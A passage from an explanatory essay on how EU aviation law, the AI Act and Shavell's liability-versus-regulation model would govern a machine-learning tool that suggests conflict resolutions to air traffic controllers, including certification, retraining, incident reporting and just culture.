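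If the FAA logged only accepted suggestions, it could see that more sectors were overloaded but might blame the weather or the software. Logging rejections as well would show that they had fallen from 45 to 25. That drop could still mean either that the software had improved or that reviewers had become less careful, so someone would have to recheck a random sample of accepted suggestions, without seeing the first reviewer's decision, and count how many should have been rejected.

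## How European law divides checks before and after use

The FAA decided largely for itself how to test SMART and when to expand it. In the European Union, several laws settle such questions in advance for equipment that advises controllers. Suppose a control centre in an EU country wants to buy a tool from a software company that trained the tool's model on recorded traffic and the instructions controllers gave at the time. When two aircraft are heading for a conflict, the tool suggests a turn or a new level, and the controller either accepts the suggestion or gives her own instruction.

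### Approval of the equipment

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768* divides ground equipment into three groups according to how directly it affects aircraft. The strictest check is certification by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

| Equipment | What it needs | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| Supports separation, collision prevention or controllers' communication with pilots | Certificate | EASA |
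| Supports navigation, surveillance or communication between ground stations | Declaration of design compliance | An approved design or production company |
| Other equipment, such as tools for managing traffic flow | Statement of compliance | Usually the organisation that uses it |

A tool that suggests how to resolve conflicts helps separate aircraft, so it needs a certificate. A flow-planning tool like SMART would probably need only a statement of compliance.

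The supplier must hold EASA's approval as a design organisation. EASA then sets the certification basis, the list of requirements the tool must meet. If novel features make the existing specifications inadequate, EASA must add "special conditions". It decides how much of the supplier's evidence to check by weighing how likely it is that a breach has gone unnoticed and how much harm it could do. It also considers novelty, complexity and the supplier's experience, so a first machine-learning tool from a new company should get close attention.

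This route is not compulsory until 12 September 2028. Before then, the centre may put the tool into operation on its own statement of compliance. After that date the tool counts as certified unless EASA finds that it falls short, and EASA has until 12 September 2030 to evaluate it. A tool introduced in January 2027 could therefore be in use for more than three and a half years before EASA finishes examining it. That is reasonable for conventional equipment, which resembles what centres already use, but for a first learned tool it postpones the most demanding check until after the tool is in use.

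### The centre's own assessment

Regulation 2017/373 makes the centre responsible for its whole "functional system", meaning its people, procedures and equipment. Before changing any part of it, the centre must identify the hazards, set safety criteria and show that the changed system will meet them. It must also specify what it will monitor afterwards to check that the system still meets them. The national authority decides whether to review the centre's argument, based on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar. If the authority reviews it, the centre must wait for approval.

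The centre's assessment can find problems that equipment certification may miss. In de Rooij's experiment, the software began the descent of Amsterdam arrivals too late because nobody had programmed a local agreement into it. EASA could certify a tool with that gap, since the agreement applies to the centre rather than to the equipment.

The same regulation requires the centre to keep its staff competent and sets detailed training rules for technicians. The licensing rules for controllers also require conversion training when controllers' working environment changes. Conversion training for this tool should cover the kinds of traffic the model handles badly as well as how to accept or refuse a suggestion.

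### Evidence about a learned model

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains why conventional assurance does not fully fit machine learning. Engineers normally break a system's purpose into detailed requirements and check the software against them. A learned model's behaviour also depends on its training data and may be hard to describe fully in such requirements.

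EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026. EASA published a proposed third issue of its AI guidance in June 2026, and in September it still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. Neither document binds the supplier yet, but EASA could use the same ideas in special conditions.

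EASA wants evidence that the training data are accurate and representative. That evidence will be hard to produce for the imagined tool. Controllers usually resolve conflicts early, so the recordings will contain few cases of aircraft already close together, when a good suggestion matters most.

The supplier also has to show that the model works on traffic that was not in its training data and that small disturbances do not make it unreliable. If a slight change in the reported wind switches the advised turn from left to right, testers need to know why. The explanation should suit the person who needs it. A controller may need only the two predicted paths and the reason for the turn, while an assessor needs to know how the supplier trained and tested the model.

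EASA's questions about human oversight cover training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and it warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Similarly, it says that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification (a formal check that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By the same reasoning, a controller's power to make the final decision is a weak argument for lighter checks if she has ten seconds to make it.

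### Reports, recordings and investigations

Once the tool is in use, Regulation 376/2014 requires controllers, pilots and technicians to report listed occurrences within 72 hours. Their organisation must tell the authority within 72 hours of learning of an occurrence. If the organisation finds a safety risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and normally complete the analysis within three months.

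A loss of separation is on the list even if nobody is hurt. A bad suggestion that the controller noticed and refused may not be on it, but she can report it voluntarily. Voluntary reports like this could be the most useful, because they reveal a fault in the tool before it contributes to a loss of separation.

The centre must also record radar data and controllers' conversations, and generally keep them for at least 30 days. To understand a bad suggestion, an analyst would also need logs like those proposed for SMART, and the alternatives the model ranked lower. EASA could require such logs through a special condition.

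Under Regulation 996/2010, an independent authority investigates accidents and serious incidents, solely to prevent future ones. A near-collision counts as a serious incident if an accident was highly probable. Anyone who receives one of the authority's safety recommendations must reply within 90 days. This rule covers only recommendations from investigators, so it would not have helped the controllers who proposed moving the helicopter route at Washington and had no right to an answer.

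If EASA finds a dangerous deficiency in certified equipment at one centre and the same deficiency is likely to exist elsewhere, EASA must issue a directive that sets out the required action and a deadline.

### What the AI Act would require

Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires "high-risk" systems to record events automatically throughout their life, so that others can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Separate articles require companies to keep these logs for at least six months.

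Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. With the imagined tool, overriding is easy because the controller just gives a different instruction. Recognising a bad suggestion in time is harder, and an override button would not help her do it.

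Article 72 of the AI Act requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the supplier to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. An incident is serious under the Act only if it leads to consequences such as death, serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. A 50-metre near miss between two airliners may therefore be a serious incident under aviation law but not under Article 73.

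*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, left Articles 12, 14 and 73 unchanged. It changed Article 72 so that the Commission will publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans, instead of a binding one, by 2 September 2027.

### Why aviation and rail follow their own rules

None of these four articles applies directly to the imagined tool. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. AI safety components of products under Section A, such as medical devices, must generally meet the Act's requirements directly if the product needs an outside assessment. Article 2(2) removes almost all of these requirements for Section B, which includes the rail interoperability directive. As amended, Article 2(2) keeps the classification rule, an option for countries to allow tests in real conditions, and the articles that change other EU laws. Rules on regulatory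 sandboxes, which are supervised test programmes, apply only once the sector's own law has incorporated the Act's requirements.

The aviation entry in Section B is narrower than this general description. Read literally, it covers only unmanned aircraft and their equipment, not tools for controllers, and the 2026 amendment did not change it. The omission makes little practical difference, because the Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components for road traffic but not for air traffic.

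The Act applies to the tool indirectly, through Article 108. When the Commission writes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment made this duty apply from 27 July 2026 and added it to seven more articles of the EU's basic aviation law.

The supplier's tool should count as a safety component, though the supplier might argue that it only makes routes more efficient. The amended Act excludes systems used solely for efficiency or convenience, but includes any whose failure would endanger health and safety. If this tool failed, it could suggest a turn that sends one aircraft towards another.

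The Commission must take into account the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include logging and human oversight but not the supplier's monitoring under Article 72 or incident reporting under Article 73. The same amendment treats machinery differently. It moved machinery to Section B but required the Commission to reflect Articles 72 and 73 in the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For Section B generally, the European Union expects sector laws to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but has set no date.

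Aviation loses little by not having Article 73, since its own reporting rules also cover events in which nobody was harmed. Article 72 would add more. Each centre monitors the tool in its own airspace and designers have to deal with reported defects, but a model may slowly get worse at several centres without causing any single event that seems worth reporting. Requiring the supplier to collect and compare the centres' data could reveal the decline, and EASA would do well to include this requirement in its specifications.

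### A similar tool on the railway

A rail company introducing software that suggests routes to signallers would use the common safety method in Regulation 402/2013. It would first judge whether the change is significant, considering factors such as novelty, complexity and how bad a failure could be. If the change is significant, the company must identify the hazards and have an independent body assess its work.

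The company can justify accepting each risk by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the design with a similar system already proven in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Few established codes cover learned models. Comparison can also mislead, as it did when the Cambrian safety report relied on an unfinished French design. For explicit estimation, the target is again 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a fault that could lead directly to a catastrophe.

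The rail tool may not have to meet that target, because the interlocking would block conflicting routes whatever the software suggested. A bad suggestion would mainly delay trains, unless it also led a signaller to override the interlocking. The air traffic tool has no equivalent barrier, because the short-term conflict alert and TCAS may warn of a problem but cannot block a controller's instruction to an aircraft.

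### Why use both kinds of control

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, compared safety rules with liability, the obligation to pay for harm afterwards. He found that neither works perfectly alone, because regulators do not know each company's risk and companies may escape paying for the harm they cause.

Shavell's working paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), sets out the mathematics. A company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that would cause harm h. The best level of care for society minimises

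x + p(x) × h

Suppose a collision would do €400 million of harm, and the chance that the tool causes one is 1% divided by its supplier's spending on care in millions of euros. If the supplier spends €1 million, the expected harm is €4 million and the total cost is €5 million. Spending €2 million halves the expected harm to €2 million and lowers the total cost to €4 million, which is the minimum.

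If liability is the only control, the supplier minimises a different sum:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here y is the supplier's assets, which limit what it can pay, and q is the chance that the victims sue it. With assets of €100 million and a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the supplier acts as if a collision would cost it €50 million. It then spends only about €0.7 million on care, and the chance of a collision is 1.4% instead of 0.5%.

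A regulator can require more care, but in Shavell's model it has to set one standard for everyone. Suppose a collision would cause €100 million of harm at half of the installations and €400 million at the others. The best single standard is about €1.6 million of care, although the right amount would be €1 million for the first group and €2 million for the second.

Combining a standard with liability can improve on this. If liability is strong enough to make the second group spend more than the standard requires, the regulator can lower the standard to suit the first group. But if the incentive is as weak as in the example above, liability has no added effect, because every supplier spends only what the standard requires.

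### Shavell's questions applied to the tool

Knowledge of the risk is divided, since the supplier knows the model, the centre knows its traffic, and EASA may learn of failures at other centres. An extended version of Shavell's model covers the case in which the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not. If companies underestimate the risk, they take even less care under liability alone, and a standard can correct the error. With machine learning, the supplier may honestly underestimate the risk, because good test results are weak evidence of how the model performs in rare situations.

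The supplier probably could not pay the damages from a collision between two large airliners. The control centre, often a state body or a company with state backing, can usually pay more, which gives it a reason to demand good evidence before it buys.

Tracing the harm to the tool would also be hard. A collision might happen after the tool makes a poor suggestion, the controller accepts it and the pilot responds late, and the tool's maker, the controller and the pilot could each blame the others. Logs would help to separate these causes. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, also treats software as a product and lets courts ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. But most bad suggestions will not lead to lawsuits, because they will harm nobody.

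All three answers support strong checks before use. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) adds a fourth consideration, administrative costs. These costs count somewhat against regulation, since every supplier needs approval while only a few would ever be sued, but the possible harm here is large enough to justify the expense.

The theory applies less to reports and investigations, because they are meant to produce knowledge rather than to make anyone pay. Shavell's model treats the regulator's ignorance as fixed, but occurrence reports reduce it, so they can improve the standard for the next tool even if liability never changes the supplier's behaviour.

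### A model retrained after approval

As traffic changes, the supplier will want to retrain its model on newer data. Under Regulation 2023/1768, EASA approves changes to certified equipment, but an approved design organisation may manage some changes itself if EASA has approved its procedure. The supplier must classify each change as minor or major. If a change is so extensive that EASA would have to redo its whole compliance investigation, the supplier needs a new certificate.

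Retraining does not fit these categories easily. The supplier can retrain a model without changing any code, yet any of the model's suggestions could be different afterwards. EASA says that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process, which suggests that retraining is a change to the design. The supplier should not be free to classify it as minor just because the code is the same. The centre would also have to assess it as a change to its functional system.

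Frequent retraining limits what experience in service can show. If ten centres use the tool day and night and the supplier retrains it every 90 days, each version runs for 21,600 hours in total. If a version runs that long without a dangerous failure, the 3/T bound supports a claim of no more than one failure in 7,200 hours. Showing that the tool meets a target of one in 100,000 hours would take about 14 times as much experience, and the supplier would replace each version long before then.

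Testers can partly solve this by comparing the new model with the old one. Suppose they run both models on 50,000 recorded conflicts and the suggestions differ in 2% of them. Controllers then review 300 of the differing cases, chosen at random, without being told which model made which suggestion. If the new model's suggestion is never worse, the testers can be 95% confident that it is worse in fewer than 1% of the differing cases, or about one conflict in 5,000 overall. If controllers instead reviewed conflicts chosen at random from the full set, they would need to review 15,000 to support the same claim.

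This method cannot find mistakes that both versions make, and the recordings may not include the new traffic that made retraining necessary. A period in shadow mode would help with the second problem. Under the AI Act, a change to a system that goes on learning in service does not require a new assessment if the supplier described the change in advance and the original assessment covered it. EASA could similarly approve a retraining procedure with fixed tests and limits, and require a new review whenever a version fails a test or goes outside the limits.

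### Punishing errors and encouraging reports

Suppose a controller accepts a bad suggestion and two aircraft lose separation. Radar will show the loss, but perhaps only she can explain that the suggestion looked normal and that she had stopped checking such suggestions weeks earlier. If she expects punishment, she has good reason not to report this.

Regulation 376/2014 therefore protects people who report. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report, and states must generally refrain from bringing proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn about only from a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk, and national criminal law can still apply. This approach, known as "just culture", tolerates honest mistakes in keeping with a person's training and experience, but not gross negligence.

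The tool makes that line harder to draw. If the centre trained the controller to use the suggestions and gave her more traffic because they saved time, her job probably required her to rely on them. A manager could still argue that she had a duty to oversee the tool and should have rejected the bad suggestion. To judge her fairly, the centre would need to know how often other controllers notice such an error in the time she had. It could find out by inserting bad suggestions into simulator exercises.

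Protecting reports may also make it harder for victims to obtain the evidence that would trace the harm to the supplier. The law reserves occurrence reports for improving safety and restricts the use of investigators' records for other purposes, although a court or another authority can sometimes order disclosure. The protection still seems worthwhile, because reports can prevent many accidents, while a lawsuit concerns only one. Automatic logs reduce the problem because they record what the tool suggested without requiring anyone to incriminate themselves.

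But logs also record how quickly each controller accepts suggestions and how often she refuses them. If managers use those figures to rank staff, controllers may start to accept or refuse suggestions to improve their figures. Regulation 376/2014 already requires organisations to consult staff representatives when they write their internal rules on just culture. The centre should use that consultation to agree who may see the logs, and for what purpose, before the tool goes into service.
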